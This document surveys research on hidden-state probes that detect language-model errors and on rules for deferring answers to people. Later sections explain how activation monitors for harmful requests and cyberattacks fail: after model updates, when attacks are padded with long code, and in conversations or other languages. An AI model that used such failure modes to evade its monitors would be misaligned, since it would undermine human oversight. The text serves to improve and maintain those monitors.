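Language models learn general patterns as well as individual facts. If most people in the training text whose surname ends in "kov" were born in Russia, a model may answer "Russia" for a person it has never encountered, with nearly the same confidence as for someone it has read about. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) explain the problem with a simplified model. Let +1 stand for one answer and −1 for the other, and suppose +1 is right for 99% of the people who share some trait. The average is then

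0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98

A system that learns the pattern will output about 0.98 for any new person with that trait. A confidence cut-off low enough to accept the facts the system has memorised will also accept this guess. Wang and colleagues prove this for certain forms of kernel regression, a simpler method that approximates very wide neural networks. A system that memorised every example and learned no patterns would make guesses easy to spot, but it would be useless for new cases. The proof applies to confidence and doesn't rule out a better signal in the hidden states.

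To test hidden states, researchers invented 20,000 people with facts such as a birthplace and an employer, and trained small models on texts about half of them. A setting called ρ controlled how often a surname determined a fact. At ρ = 0 the surname gave no clue, and at ρ = 0.9 it determined the fact for nine people in ten. The researchers then tested whether the detectors could distinguish answers about people in the training texts from answers about new people, created by changing middle names.

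Some detectors worked well at ρ = 0. All of them got worse as ρ rose, including linear probes on the best layer, and most barely worked at 0.9. The same happened when Wang and colleagues added the biographies to the training of an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters. The new people don't exist, so this experiment tests whether a detector can distinguish recall from guessing, not right answers from wrong ones, and it shows that a strong enough pattern makes a guess look like recall.

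Real training text has no such setting, so for existing models the researchers measured how often the things named in a question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles:

overlap = (articles that mention both) / (articles that mention either)

If 10 articles mention both and 60 mention at least one, the overlap is about 0.17. In one of their examples, a model had to say which academic society the computer scientist Sarita Adve joined in 2020. It named the Association for Computing Machinery instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The phrase "computer scientist" has an overlap of 0.079 with the wrong society and 0.010 with the right one.

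On SimpleQA, the detectors' AUROC fell steadily as the overlap rose, for both GPT-OSS-20B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. On the 20% of questions with the highest overlap, most detectors, including linear probes, were barely better than chance. The researchers could access GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3 only through an online service, so they could measure only stated confidence and consistency for those models, and both rose with overlap. This evidence is weaker than that from the controlled experiment because questions with high overlap may differ in other ways, such as how famous their subjects are.

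#### The same steps as recall

Cheang and colleagues looked for the reason in the model's attention. When a model recalls a fact, attention copies information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. To find out which errors arise in the same way, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They attributed an error to a strong association if the change was larger than the average for correct answers.

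For LLaMA-3-8B, 1,406 errors fell into this group and 7,381 did not. At layer 25, the hidden states for errors without a strong association were fairly similar to one another and separate from those for correct answers. The states for errors with a strong association overlapped almost completely with those for correct answers.

A probe on the last token had an AUROC of 0.93 when separating correct answers from errors without a strong association, but only 0.69 when the errors had one. For Mistral-7B, the AUROCs were 0.92 and 0.63. Token probability and the subject's Wikipedia page views both performed at about chance in separating correct answers from errors with a strong association.

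This overlap is partly true by definition, because the researchers selected those errors for relying on the subject's name as strongly as correct answers do. But corrupting the hidden states at other points, which played no role in the selection, also had similar effects on these errors and on correct answers. The questions covered only parents, spouses and birth dates, so the proportions may differ for other kinds of questions. Errors of this kind made up about 29% of all errors about the most viewed people but 1% for the least viewed, so a test set full of obscure subjects will understate the problem.

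### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

Some confident errors come from how a question is asked rather than from a false association. For *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, then put a short story before each one. In one story, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, which contains a few spelling mistakes, two students are preparing for a test. With the story added, the models got some of these questions wrong.

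Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still fell on the "certain" side. Instruction-tuned models made their errors with greater certainty. About a fifth of Mistral-7B's errors had a first-token probability above 0.5, whereas about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's errors had one above 0.9.

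These errors recur across the two stories more often than chance would predict. For Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, the confident errors under the two stories overlapped by 28%, compared with 5% for random selections of its errors. The researchers also discarded any error that might have been a correct answer in different words.

Since the model can answer these questions, a system could catch some of the errors by asking again without the surrounding text. A developer who runs the consistent-error test should therefore include a few rewordings. The answer may also be readable from hidden states. A later version of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi et al., 2025) includes a probe-based method that does better on these errors than existing methods.

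### What the signal represents

Researchers disagree about what a correctness probe detects. One view is that models often encode the right answer but fail to give it. This explains why Orgad and colleagues' probe could pick out right answers that the model rarely wrote, and why Simhi and colleagues' models erred on questions they could answer. The new lie detector also supports this view, because it identified the truth while the model was playing a character who denied it. If this were the full explanation, better training data should let probes catch most confident errors. But Cheang and colleagues trained probes on exactly the right examples, and the results were still weak on errors with a strong association.

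Cheang and colleagues argue instead that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, true or false. This explains the failures on strong associations and the entity features that are active for famous names whatever the question. It also explains why a direction learned from trivia works on other recall questions but not on word problems. It explains the results that remain above chance less well. In Tan and colleagues' study, probes still reached 0.75 on consistent errors in a dataset they hadn't trained on. Kirin's probe could distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same logic puzzle, which requires little recall of facts.

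Yona and colleagues suggest that models often lack the information needed to separate right from wrong answers. This would explain why a second model helps with consistent errors, and why asking a model to reconsider often does little. They also point to research in which developers trained models to confess when they had broken a rule. The training worked for deliberate violations but not for hallucinations, as one would expect if the model lacks the information needed to identify them.

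Yona and colleagues present their view as a conjecture, and some of their other evidence for it is less direct. They report that AUROCs for factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85, but their examples come mostly from semantic entropy and other signals in the output, which can't show what the hidden states lack. They also cite the confident errors that Simhi and colleagues found, but in those cases the model did have the right answer, at least when the question came without a story.

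The three views are more compatible than the dispute suggests because each describes a different kind of error. Suppose a model gives 1912 as the year a museum opened, when the correct year is 1921. If it answers correctly when the question is worded more plainly, it has stored the correct date, and a probe may be able to detect that. If its training data included both dates but it associates the museum more strongly with 1912, its activations will look much like those for correct recall, though they may retain some trace of the conflict. If every training text gave 1912, the model has learned the wrong date as fact, and a probe can't be expected to distinguish it from a true one except by using the type of question to estimate the chance of error.

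No one knows how often each case occurs in real use. To find out, a study would have to take consistent errors on a held-out dataset, match them with consistent right answers about equally familiar subjects, and check whether the model gives the right answer under any rewording of the question. Each of these studies makes only part of this comparison.

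## Turning a score into a decision to answer or defer

Once a system has scored an answer, it must either give that answer or defer the query to a person. The best cut-off score depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a deferral.

### The cost rule

Let a wrong answer cost 1 and a deferral cost m on the same scale. If an answer has probability p of being right, delivering it costs 1 − p on average and deferring it costs m. Delivering is at least as good when 1 − p is no more than m, which gives the rule:

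deliver if p ≥ 1 − m

If a wrong answer costs a firm $500 and an expert's time costs $25 per query, deferring costs 5% as much as a wrong answer, so the system should deliver only answers that are at least 95% likely to be correct. If the expert gets 10% of the deferred queries wrong, each deferral costs another $50 on average. That raises the ratio to 15% and lowers the cut-off to 85%. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, traces rules of this kind to a 1970 paper by Chow.

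The rule depends on p being calibrated. Suppose m is 0.1, so the cut-off is 0.9, but answers scored 0.9 are right only 70% of the time. Delivering one of them leads to an average loss of 0.3, three times the loss from deferring it.

In some settings, the harm done by a wrong answer or an unnecessary deferral is hard to quantify. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a self-driving system that hands control back to the driver when it doesn't need to. Rather than assign values to these harms, they set a maximum acceptable error rate for the cases the system handles itself and let it handle as many cases as that rate allows.

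### Error against coverage

Coverage is the share of queries for which the system delivers an answer. Take five answers with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, of which the second and the last are wrong. Lowering the cut-off one answer at a time gives:

| Lowest score delivered | Coverage | Error among delivered answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 60% | 33% |
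| 0.6 | 80% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 40% |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. With a perfect ranking, the error would stay at 0% up to 60% coverage. Almost any detector can lower its error by answering fewer questions, so *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares methods at the same coverage.

Even a perfect ranking must withhold a minimum share of answers to meet an error target. If a share μ of all answers is wrong and the target is α, Kotte gives this minimum as

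(μ − α) / (1 − α)

If 20% of a model's answers are wrong and the target error rate for delivered answers is 5%, a system must withhold at least about 15.8% of answers, even if its score separates right from wrong perfectly. Out of 1,000 answers, withholding 158 wrong ones leaves 42 errors among 842 delivered answers, or 5.0%. Kotte found an average error rate of 62% on factual questions for five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. At that rate, meeting a 10% target would mean withholding at least 57.8% of answers. Real systems also withhold some right answers, so the actual share is higher.

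Some scores can't meet a strict error target while still letting the model answer a useful share of questions. Semantic entropy is zero whenever the model's answers are consistent, so no cut-off can separate consistent right answers from consistent wrong ones. Phillips and colleagues found that for Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, entropy-based scores could not bring the error down to 15% unless the model withheld nearly all its answers. When they tuned the cut-off to a stricter target, the actual error stayed well above that target. Adding a correctness probe brought the error much closer to it.

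#### Calibrating on separate data

The developer should choose the cut-off using graded answers that the probe was not trained on. Phillips and colleagues choose the most permissive cut-off that keeps the observed error rate among delivered answers at or below the target. The developer then needs another batch of graded answers to measure the error rate fairly, as when choosing a layer.

To use the cost rule, the developer also has to turn scores into probabilities. A common method is isotonic regression, which replaces each score with an observed share of right answers and never gives a higher score a lower probability. Suppose answers scored near 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 were right 62%, 58% and 81% of the time, with equal numbers in each group. The first two groups are out of order, so the method merges them and gives both a probability of 0.60. The result is a step function. All answers on one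 step share the same probability, so a calibration set that produces only a few steps allows only a few possible cut-offs.

### The same detector on a more accurate model

Consider a hypothetical detector that catches 70% of wrong answers and also flags 10% of right ones. The system defers every flagged answer. For 1,000 queries, the results depend heavily on how often the model is wrong:

| | 200 answers wrong | 20 answers wrong |
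|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 140 | 14 |
| Right answers flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Answers delivered | 780 | 888 |
| Wrong answers delivered | 60 (7.7%) | 6 (0.7%) |
| Flags that are justified | 140 of 220 (64%) | 14 of 112 (12.5%) |

The detector removes 70% of the errors in both cases. But with the more accurate model, a person has to review eight answers to find one error, compared with fewer than two for the other model.

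Whether that is worthwhile depends on m. If a deferral costs 0.2, the detector cuts the weaker model's total cost from 200 to 60 + 220 × 0.2 = 104, but raises the stronger model's from 20 to 6 + 112 × 0.2 = 28.4. With the stronger model, the organisation would do better to switch the detector off, even though 14 more errors would get through.

A developer who upgrades the model should therefore recalibrate the score instead of keeping the old cut-off. After recalibration, a flagged answer from the stronger model has an 87.5% chance of being right, so the cost rule with m = 0.2 would deliver it. For half the flagged answers to be wrong while the detector still catches 14 of the 20 errors, it could flag at most 14 of the 980 right answers, or 1.4%. The 70% catch rate may also drop if more of the stronger model's errors are consistent.

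### HARISSA: answer, reason longer or defer

Alkiek and colleagues built HARISSA to decide when a small local model should use more computation and when it should defer to a person. They tested it on multiple-choice questions from MedQA (clinical exams), MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) and BBH (reasoning tasks).

In the "device" setting, a single model, Qwen 3.5 4B, can answer directly or reason at length first. In the "server" setting, the system can choose among Qwen 3.5 models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, all answering without the long reasoning. The researchers judge each policy by its average cost:

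cost = share of queries answered wrongly + λ × seconds per query + m × share of queries deferred

λ is set so that a gain of one percentage point in accuracy justifies an extra 10 seconds per query on the device and an extra half second on the server.

#### Training and thresholds

Alkiek and colleagues apply each way of answering to every training question (10,178 for MedQA) and grade the answers with a program. They then fine-tune the model with low-rank adapters so that its pre-answer state predicts which ways of answering will succeed, and its answer state predicts whether its answer is right. Next, they fit logistic regression probes to the fine-tuned model's hidden states and calibrate the probes by isotonic regression on separate questions. Fine-tuning changed accuracy by at most 1.7 points.

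For each query, HARISSA goes through the ways of answering from cheapest to most expensive:

1. If the pre-answer probe's probability for this way of answering is below the skip threshold, move on to the next without generating anything.
2. Otherwise, generate an answer. If the answer probe's probability is at or above the fall-through threshold, keep the answer and stop. If not, discard it and move on.
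3. If no answer has passed by the time only the most expensive way is left, generate that answer and keep it.
4. Deliver the kept answer if its probability is at or above the deferral threshold. Otherwise, pass the query to a person.

For example, suppose the thresholds are 0.3 for attempting a direct answer, 0.6 for accepting it, and 0.6 for accepting an answer written after longer reasoning. The pre-answer probe gives a direct answer a 0.5 probability of being correct, so the model writes one. The answer probe scores that answer 0.4, so the system discards it and has the model reason at length. If the new answer scores 0.75, the user receives it, and if it scores 0.55, the query goes to a person.

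#### Accuracy and time

With deferral switched off, the device results on MedQA were:

| Policy | Accuracy | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 78.8% | 9.8 |
| Majority of three direct answers | 80.0% | 29.1 |
| HARISSA | 85.7% | 33.0 |
| Always reason at length | 86.2% | 81.0 |

HARISSA answered every question directly and then reasoned on 28.6% of them, which accounts for its time of 33.0 seconds (9.8 + 0.286 × 81.0). Reasoning on the same share of questions chosen at random would give only about 81% accuracy, so the probe was good at finding the questions where reasoning helped. FrugalGPT, an earlier system that scores the text of each answer with a separate classifier, reached 85.6% but reasoned on 75% of the questions.

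The policy's decisions depended almost entirely on the answer probe, which had an AUROC of 0.83 on MedQA, compared with 0.63 for the pre-answer probe. Because the pre-answer probe was so weak, the best skip threshold on the device was zero, and the policy never skipped anything. Removing the skip should therefore have changed nothing, but the version without it scored 86.6% at 39.7 seconds, so differences of about a point between versions of the policy mean little.

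How much time HARISSA saves depends on the model. With the 8-billion-parameter model Cogito, reasoning helped so much on MedQA that HARISSA used it on every question and saved no time.

The pre-answer probe was more useful on the server, where skipping the smallest model avoids several seconds of writing. On MedQA, HARISSA reached 81.8% accuracy in 11.6 seconds. Without the skip, accuracy fell to 75.5% and the time rose to 13.3 seconds. But the 4-billion-parameter model alone got 78.8% in 9.8 seconds. Much of the benefit therefore came from avoiding a 2-billion-parameter model that is wrong more than half the time. On MedMCQA, HARISSA got 60.2% in 7.1 seconds, while the 4-billion-parameter model alone got 63.1% in 7.8 seconds, which is the better result under the researchers' own weighting of accuracy against time.

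#### What deferral removes

The next table shows the device results with deferral switched on. The middle columns give wrong answers as a share of all queries, and the last column gives the remaining wrong answers as a share of delivered queries.

| Questions | Deferred | Wrong without deferral | Wrong with deferral | Error among delivered answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 8.7% | 14.3% | 9.7% | 10.6% |
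| MedMCQA | 23.7% | 31.5% | 17.4% | 22.8% |
| BBH | 4.2% | 11.3% | 7.4% | 7.7% |

For every 1,000 MedQA questions, the system defers 87. It would have answered 46 of these wrongly and 41 correctly. Deferring them removes 32% of the wrong answers, compared with 8.7% for deferring 87 questions at random. But 97 of the 913 answers it gives (10.6%) are still wrong. Deferring 87 questions to avoid 46 errors is worthwhile if a deferral is less than about half as bad as an error.

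Alkiek and colleagues used the same value for the deferral threshold and the fall-through threshold. The two should differ, because the fall-through threshold reflects the trade-off between accuracy and seconds, while the deferral threshold should depend on the cost of a person's time. On the server, where each second counts 20 times as much as on the device, the system deferred no questions from either medical set with the shared threshold, so it answered 18.2% of MedQA questions and 39.8% of MedMCQA questions incorrectly. A developer should set the deferral threshold to 1 − m.

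The researchers also compared the probe with other signals, deferring 10% of queries with each. On BBH on the device, deferring by the probe left wrong answers on 4.9% of all queries, compared with 7.6% when deferring by the probability of the whole answer. The probe did best in five of the six combinations of question set and setting. The exception was MedMCQA on the server, where it was about a percentage point worse than both the answer's probability and the gap between the raw scores of the top two options. The probe was trained on thousands of graded questions of the same kind, while these two token signals used no graded answers, so a fairer test would also train a classifier on the token signals.

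### Ranking answers for a fixed amount of review

In many organisations, reviewers can check only a certain number of answers a day. The system can then send them the lowest-scoring answers, with no probability cut-off. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested this on FinQA, a set of questions that require calculations from company filings. The paper also makes the fairer comparison, against a trained classifier that combines token probabilities with the model's own judgement of its answer.

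Qwen3-8B answered 69.9% of the questions correctly. If reviewers checked 20% of its answers, they would catch 45% of all errors using the probe's ranking, 38% using the combined classifier, and 20% by choosing answers at random. Even with the probe, about 21% of the unchecked answers would be wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B, reviewers would catch 38% of errors with either the probe or the combined classifier.

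The probe's advantage was largest for answers that the model repeated in all eight extra samples. With the same 20% review budget, the probe caught 40% of Qwen3-8B's errors among these consistent answers, while the combined classifier caught 25%. When reviewers looked only at consistent answers, checking the 5% with the lowest probe scores caught only 17% of the errors, although 79% of the checked answers were wrong. Checking the lowest-scoring 30% caught 60% of the errors, and 45% of the checked answers were wrong.

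Part of the probe's score comes from surface features of the text. In a pilot, the same kind of probe reached an AUROC of 0.625 on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, which encodes nothing about finance. Moving a probe between FinQA and a second financial dataset also lowered its AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16. Wang therefore recommends using the probe to prioritize answers for review, not to certify them.

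### Guaranteeing an error rate

A developer who wants more assurance than a good result on one test set can use a method from Geifman and El-Yaniv. It chooses a cut-off so that, with high probability, the true error rate among delivered answers is below a target. They worked with image classifiers, but the method applies to any score.

Suppose the system would deliver n of the graded answers at a certain cut-off, and k of those are wrong. The upper bound b on the true error rate is the solution of

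(sum over j from 0 to k of C(n, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ) = δ

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of n, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true error rate were b. If the true rate were higher than b, the probability of seeing k or fewer errors would be below δ.

With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. A bound of 1% at 95% confidence then requires 0.99ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which takes 299 delivered answers. With one error, it takes 473. Only delivered answers count, so a system with 50% coverage needs about 600 graded answers to get 299.

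A good system can easily fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of giving 299 answers without an error, so a developer should plan to grade many more answers than the minimum. The bound also assumes the grades are correct, so a grader that misses even a few wrong answers can invalidate a 1% guarantee.

#### Correcting for many cut-offs

The calculation assumes that the developer chose the cut-off in advance. If a developer tests 20 bad cut-offs, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes would be 64% if the tests were independent. Neighbouring cut-offs let through many of the same answers, so the real chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

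A simple correction is to divide δ by the number of cut-offs tested. Geifman and El-Yaniv keep this number small with a binary search, which halves the range of possible cut-offs at each step. With 5,000 graded answers, the search takes 13 steps. Dividing a δ of 0.05 by 13 raises the number of error-free answers needed for a 1% bound from 299 to 554.

They applied the method to CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, using about 5,000 graded pictures and a confidence level of 99.9%. With a target error rate of 1%, the classifier answered on 78.6% of the test pictures and got 0.92% of those wrong.

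Testing the cut-offs in a fixed order avoids having to divide δ among them. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) uses half of the calibration data to propose cut-offs and the other half to test them from strictest to most permissive, stopping at the first failure. The procedure can accept a bad cut-off only if the first bad one in the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. The developer must fix the list before looking at the second half of the data.

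The error level a method guarantees can differ from the level it uses to test cut-offs, so both are worth checking. *IntroConformal* (2026), which uses internal signals from models that read both images and text, tests each cut-off at a level of 10% but guarantees a level of 17.0%.

### What conformal methods promise

Many recent guarantees come from conformal prediction, which compares a new score with the scores of past graded examples. It assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new query and the graded examples are equally likely to appear in any order. The guarantees differ, and some are weaker than they sound.

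Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, limit the wrong answers a system delivers as a share of all queries, including those it doesn't answer. Their score uses token probabilities, but the same procedure works with a probe's score. The developer grades n answers, multiplies n + 1 (the graded answers plus the new query) by the target share, and rounds down to get j. The cut-off is the score of the j-th most confident wrong answer, and the system delivers only answers with more confident scores. With 399 graded answers and a target of 5%, j is 20, so the system would deliver 19 of the wrong answers (4.8% of the 399).

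On a set of hard mathematics problems, with a target of wrong answers to at most 6.5% of all queries, Qwen3-8B delivered wrong answers to 5.8% and right answers to only 16.6%, so about 26% of the answers users received were wrong. On another set, 7.1% of all queries got wrong answers, slightly over the target. The guarantee allows this because it holds on average over possible calibration sets, not for each one.

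*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) instead limits the share of good answers that the system flags. The hypothetical detector that flags 10% of right answers would meet a 10% limit with both models, but 7.7% of delivered answers would be wrong for one model and 0.7% for the other.

#### Guarantees with hidden states

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, target correctness among delivered answers. They adjust the model's confidence by measuring how strongly its feed-forward layers, which store much of its factual knowledge, change the hidden state. Their lower bound is approximately

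(share of right answers kept × model accuracy) / coverage

If the model is right 60% of the time and the cut-off keeps 95% of the right answers at 80% coverage, the bound on the share of delivered answers that are correct is 0.95 × 0.60 / 0.80, or about 71%. The calculation uses the accuracy observed on the calibration set as if it were exact, so the bound is less reliable when that set is small. Across six datasets, an average of 75.0% of delivered answers were correct, the best result among the methods compared.

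*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) sets separate limits on how often a system answers questions that have no determinate answer and how often it gives wrong answers to questions that do. A probe on the pre-answer state detects unanswerable questions, and token probabilities indicate whether an attempted answer is right. The system may answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and deliver at most 50% of the wrong answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the system delivered 75% of the right answers with both limits certified together at 90% confidence. Using token probabilities alone, it delivered only 31%. These percentages are based on 16 right answers in the test set.

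Small samples also limited what Wagner could certify. For Qwen2.5-3B, the system answered one of 28 unanswerable questions, which put the upper bound on that rate at 16%, just over the 15% limit. No model could meet a limit on wrong answers stricter than 50%, partly because each certification set contained only 18 to 22 wrong answers. Wagner also warns that trying several limits and reporting the one that passed would void the guarantee.

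Wagner tested the procedure on 100 random splits of the data for each model. The procedure issued a certificate 68 times for Llama-3.1-8B but only 18 times for Gemma 2 2B. When it issued one, wrong answers exceeded the limit on the test data in at most 5.6% of cases, close to the 5% the method allows.

A guarantee from risk control doesn't make a weak score more useful. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) applied the same kind of risk control to different rules for ending reasoning early. On MATH, a rule based on a hidden-state probe saved 14.1% of the computation, while a rule based on the model's provisional answers saved 25.2%.

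All of these guarantees hold on average over many queries. Under a 5% limit, the system could be wrong on 1% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones if hard ones are rare enough. According to *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026), an exact guarantee for each individual query is impossible with a finite sample without strong assumptions. A developer can certify groups of questions separately, such as those about drug doses and those about diagnoses, but each group then needs enough graded answers of its own.

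### When the queries change

A bound on the error rate applies only to the kind of query used to calculate it. If a hospital calibrates its system on routine questions and then opens it to specialists, the error rate on the specialists' questions could exceed the bound.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) measured this effect with a target error of 10%. A cut-off calibrated on easy questions gave a Qwen model an error rate of 23.3% on the hard questions it answered. A cut-off calibrated on hard questions was safe on easy ones but withheld almost all the answers.

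Kotte applied cut-offs chosen on one dataset to another in 16 cases where the model's overall error rate was above the target. With the transferred cut-off, the error rate still exceeded the target in 14 of them. Adjusting the cut-off after each graded answer didn't prevent this, although it reduced violations of the target from 60% to 4% when the queries changed gradually.

Kotte's scores came from the model's output, but using hidden states instead doesn't remove the problem. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) used information from every layer to choose a set of possible answers to each question. When the subject changed, this gave a better balance between keeping the sets small and including a correct answer. They state that the method does not restore the formal guarantee.

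*LYNX* (2025) uses a hidden-state probe to stop a model's reasoning early. A strict guarantee would have required calibration questions from every test set, but the standard mathematics competitions have no spare questions. The probe still worked well on several of these competitions, which is evidence that it transfers.

A system can at least become more cautious when it detects a change. *SHIFT-JEV* keeps a separate cut-off for each known kind of query. For a query that looks unfamiliar, it uses the stricter of two cut-offs, one certified on ordinary data and the other on data chosen to imitate a change. This can't guarantee the error rate on a new kind of query, which may not resemble either calibration set.

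The rule for withholding answers can also be adjusted during use. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) updates it as feedback arrives, without assuming that the queries stay the same. The method is meant to shrink the average excess over the error target as the number of queries grows, so the system can still exceed the target early on. It also requires someone to check whether delivered answers were right. In a hospital, a doctor might check a random sample every week, including answers with high scores, because checking only deferred queries would miss the errors that got through.

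## Keeping the signal valid when the model changes

A probe is a fixed list of weights, fitted to the hidden states of one model under one set of conditions. After launch, the developer may retrain the model or rewrite its instructions, and users may hold longer conversations or switch to another language. The probe will keep producing plausible scores even if they no longer predict correctness, so a failure can go unnoticed unless someone checks.

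### New model weights

Most of the evidence on model updates comes from probes that detect harmful requests or private data rather than wrong answers. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two models, updated the models in up to twelve ways, and tested the old probes on the new versions. After quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, the probes' AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of tests. After fine-tuning with low-rank adapters, it fell by that much in 43% to 54% of tests, and in about 14% it ended up below 0.70.

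Tsatsos (2026) had better results in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. He trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two models derived from each, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on text from DeepSeek-R1. The AUROC never fell by more than 0.015, although the mean-shift direction turned by 17° to 35°. After a turn of 30°, the old direction still captures about 87% (cos 30°) of the distance between the two groups' averages, which can be enough to rank most prompts correctly.

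The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Tsatsos trained on XSTest, which pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones that use the same alarming words, and Duan's most stable probe used XSTest too. That probe had a large drop in only 8% of tests, compared with 57% for the probe that detected personal data. How well a probe survives an update therefore depends partly on what it detects. Probes for true and false statements also did well in the 2025 paper *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, where probes trained on the base version of Mistral-7B were at least about as accurate on the chat version as probes trained on the chat version.

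Updating a model can also invalidate the labels used to train a correctness probe, because they record whether the old model's answers were right. Labels for whether a request is harmful remain valid, since they don't depend on the model. If an update teaches a hospital's model the correct dose of a drug, the old pre-answer probe may still predict an error.

Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fitted a linear map from the new hidden states to the old ones, and gave the mapped states to the old probe. The method worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, although a case counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. If the probe predicts correctness before the model answers, the map might only restore its predictions of the old model's mistakes rather than the new model's.

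Refitting the probe on new graded answers is safer. In Duan's tests, new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. But refitting can't restore information that a probe can no longer read from the new hidden states. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning. An unchanged probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and a refitted one reached only 0.792.

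A probe needs rechecking even if only the model's numeric precision changes. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) accidentally ran a model at a different precision than the one used to fit the probe, and the probe's AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16.

### New prompts, longer conversations and different users

A developer can also invalidate a probe without changing the model's weights, for instance by using a new closing instruction, which changes the pre-answer state. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance, and cites a study in which Azaria and Mitchell's classifier failed on negated versions of its own training statements. Rathmayr and colleagues require the probe to be used with the same prompt template it was trained on.

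Conversations can reverse the signal. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction that separates right from wrong answers to general yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then replayed conversations to Gemma 3 27B and tested the direction after each turn. In one conversation, the assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. By then, the direction scored false answers about the conversation's subject higher than true ones on average, while answers to general questions kept roughly their original scores.

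A developer who tests a probe only on general facts would miss this change, so some test questions must be about the subject of the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues chose dramatic role-plays, so their results don't show how often ordinary conversations have this effect.

Very long inputs can hide the signal. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 14% of attacks in short prompts but 99% of those surrounded by long stretches of code. A probe that learns how much weight to give each token missed 10% and 88%.

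Averaging a probe's scores across tokens can fail on long inputs because the many ordinary tokens outweigh the few that matter. Suppose 20 tokens of a harmful request each score 10, all other tokens score −1, and the probe flags any input with an average above 0. The average is 1.2 in a 100-token prompt, which the probe flags, but almost exactly −1 in a 900,000-token prompt, which it misses. A correctness probe that averages over a long document could miss a single invented citation in the same way.

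Kramár and colleagues' preferred design averages over short windows of tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks, even though they had trained it on short prompts. Training the earlier weighted probe on long inputs also worked, but took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. Taking the highest score can cause false alarms on long inputs. One variant wrongly flagged 82% of harmless long inputs, while the preferred design flagged 1.2%.

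If new users' questions change how often a model is right, a signal can lose its calibration even if it still ranks answers well. In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, Singh (2026) had three open models answer questions about passages in English, Hindi and Hinglish, a mixture of the two languages. Probes trained on English answers ranked the Hinglish ones with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.94. But Llama 3.1 8B answered 86.4% of the questions correctly in English and only 24.4% in Hinglish.

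Suppose a probe calibrated on the English answers gives a Hinglish answer a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If only the share of right answers has changed, the correct odds are

9 × (0.244 / 0.756) / (0.864 / 0.136) ≈ 0.46

This is a probability of about 31%. A system with a cut-off of 0.9 would deliver the answer anyway. The real fall in accuracy may be smaller, because Singh graded by word overlap, which can reject a correct answer written in the other language. He also made the Hinglish text by replacing words in Hindi questions and passages, so it may differ from what people type.

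### A maintenance routine

Duan recommends checking probes after any change to a model's weights. For a correctness probe, the full routine could be:

1. Before releasing new weights, a new numeric precision or a new prompt template, run a stored set of questions through the changed system. Grade the new answers, refit the probe, and choose the cut-off again on separate data.
2. Every week, grade a random sample of delivered answers and another of flagged ones.
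3. Compare the scores with the share of right answers at each score level, separately for each main language and type of query.
4. Track coverage every day, which requires no grading.
5. If errors or coverage leave a range chosen in advance, defer the affected queries to a person until a refitted probe passes its test.

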